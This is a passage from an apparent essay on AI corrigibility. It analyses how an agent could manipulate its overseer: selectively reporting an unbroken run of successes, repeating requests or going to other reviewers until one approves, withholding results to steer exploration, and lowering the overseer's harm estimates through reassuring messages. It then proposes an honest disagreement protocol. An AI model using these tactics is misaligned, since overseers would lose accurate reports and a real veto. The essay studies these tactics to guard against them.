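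The agent could also mislead the overseer by presenting one unbroken run of successes as a complete trial, without picking out scattered successes. If the 5 failures fall at random among the 40 tests, there is about an 80% chance of at least 12 successes in a row. To guard against this, she needs to know how many tests were run, and that count should come from a log the agent can't edit.

A rule against lying would not prevent this. Nayebi's agent earns its full reward for truthfulness if every statement it makes is true, so a report of 12 successful tests would earn it. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* sets a broader standard, under which a corrigible agent has no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators. Carey and Everitt describe corrigibility as following a person's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them".

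A practical test is whether the overseer would still approve if she knew how the agent had chosen what to tell her and when. The selective report and repeated requests both fail this test. If haste or distraction leads her to approve 25% of requests for an action she thinks is bad, five requests give the agent a 76% chance of at least one approval, without any new evidence. Taking the same request to one reviewer after another has the same effect.

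#### Withholding information to encourage exploration

In *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (2014), the economists Kremer, Mansour and Perry ask how a planner can persuade people to try options that each of them would rather leave to others. They propose giving recommendations without revealing all the results behind them.

In a simplified example, a familiar tool saves each team either 0 or 4 hours, and a new tool either saves 5 or wastes 3, with both outcomes equally likely for each tool. Each tool's value is fixed, and one use reveals it. The first team uses the familiar tool because it saves 2 hours on average, compared with 1 for the new tool. If it turns out to save 4 hours and everyone hears about it, nobody will ever try the new tool, although there is a 50% chance that it is better.

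Suppose the planner instead tells the second team only which tool to use. It recommends the new tool whenever the familiar one saved nothing, and also one time in three when it saved 4 hours. A team that is told to use the new tool then has a 3/4 chance of gaining 1 hour on average and a 1/4 chance of losing 3. The expected gain equals the expected loss, so the team has no reason to refuse, and later teams benefit from what it learns.

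Nobody in this scheme believes anything false, and everyone can know how the planner decides. But it works only because the second team doesn't know the first team's result. If it knew, it would refuse whenever the planner was exploring. An overseer has a veto so that she can refuse in such cases. An agent should therefore use this method on her only if she has agreed to it beforehand and can see the results whenever she asks.

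#### Changing what the overseer wants

An agent could also win approval by changing how much the overseer minds a failure. Suppose she knows that the method fails 1% of the time and puts the harm of a failure at 200 units. If months of reassuring messages lowered that figure to 20, the value she expects from a run would rise from −1.01 to +0.79, although the method had not improved.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues study systems that can change what people want. It is hard to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. The messages helped the overseer according to her later values, but led her to accept a bad risk according to her earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each one either encouraged undesirable influence or made the system too cautious.

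An agent can't avoid all influence on the overseer's harm estimate, because some facts should change it. If the overseer learns that another office keeps a complete copy of the records, she has good reason to lower her figure of 200. She should write down her risk and harm estimates before the discussion starts. If she later approves because her harm estimate fell, someone can check whether a new fact about the consequences explains the change, and should review the approval if none does.

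### A protocol for disagreement

These arguments support the same conduct whether the overseer or the agent turns out to be wrong. For the migration, it has five steps:

1. The agent complies. It doesn't run the migration, and it doesn't pursue the same result by another route that she has not approved. If it is unsure how far her refusal extends, it asks.
2. It states its disagreement once, with a probability. For example, it reports that it puts the failure rate at 1%, that the break-even risk is 4.8%, and that it sees a 5% chance that the live rate is above that. It explains what evidence these figures rest on, then asks for her own estimate and whether she objects to anything besides failure. It saves such messages for disagreements that matter, because an agent that contests every veto teaches her to skip what it writes.
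3. It offers a trial whose possible loss she can accept on her own figures, such as a small table with a tested snapshot. Before the first run, it states how many runs it proposes and what result would make it withdraw the idea.
4. It reports every result, including failed and abandoned runs and any tests from before the proposal. If it leaves details out to keep the report short, it gives the totals and a link to the full log.
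5. It accepts a refusal of the trial as well. It doesn't ask again until it has new evidence or a date that she chose has arrived, and it doesn't look for a more lenient reviewer. It records the disagreement where the people responsible for her decisions can find it, since they may have a longer horizon than she does. Until one of them or the overseer herself decides otherwise, the company uses the old method and forgoes what the agent believes to be 0.79 units a month.
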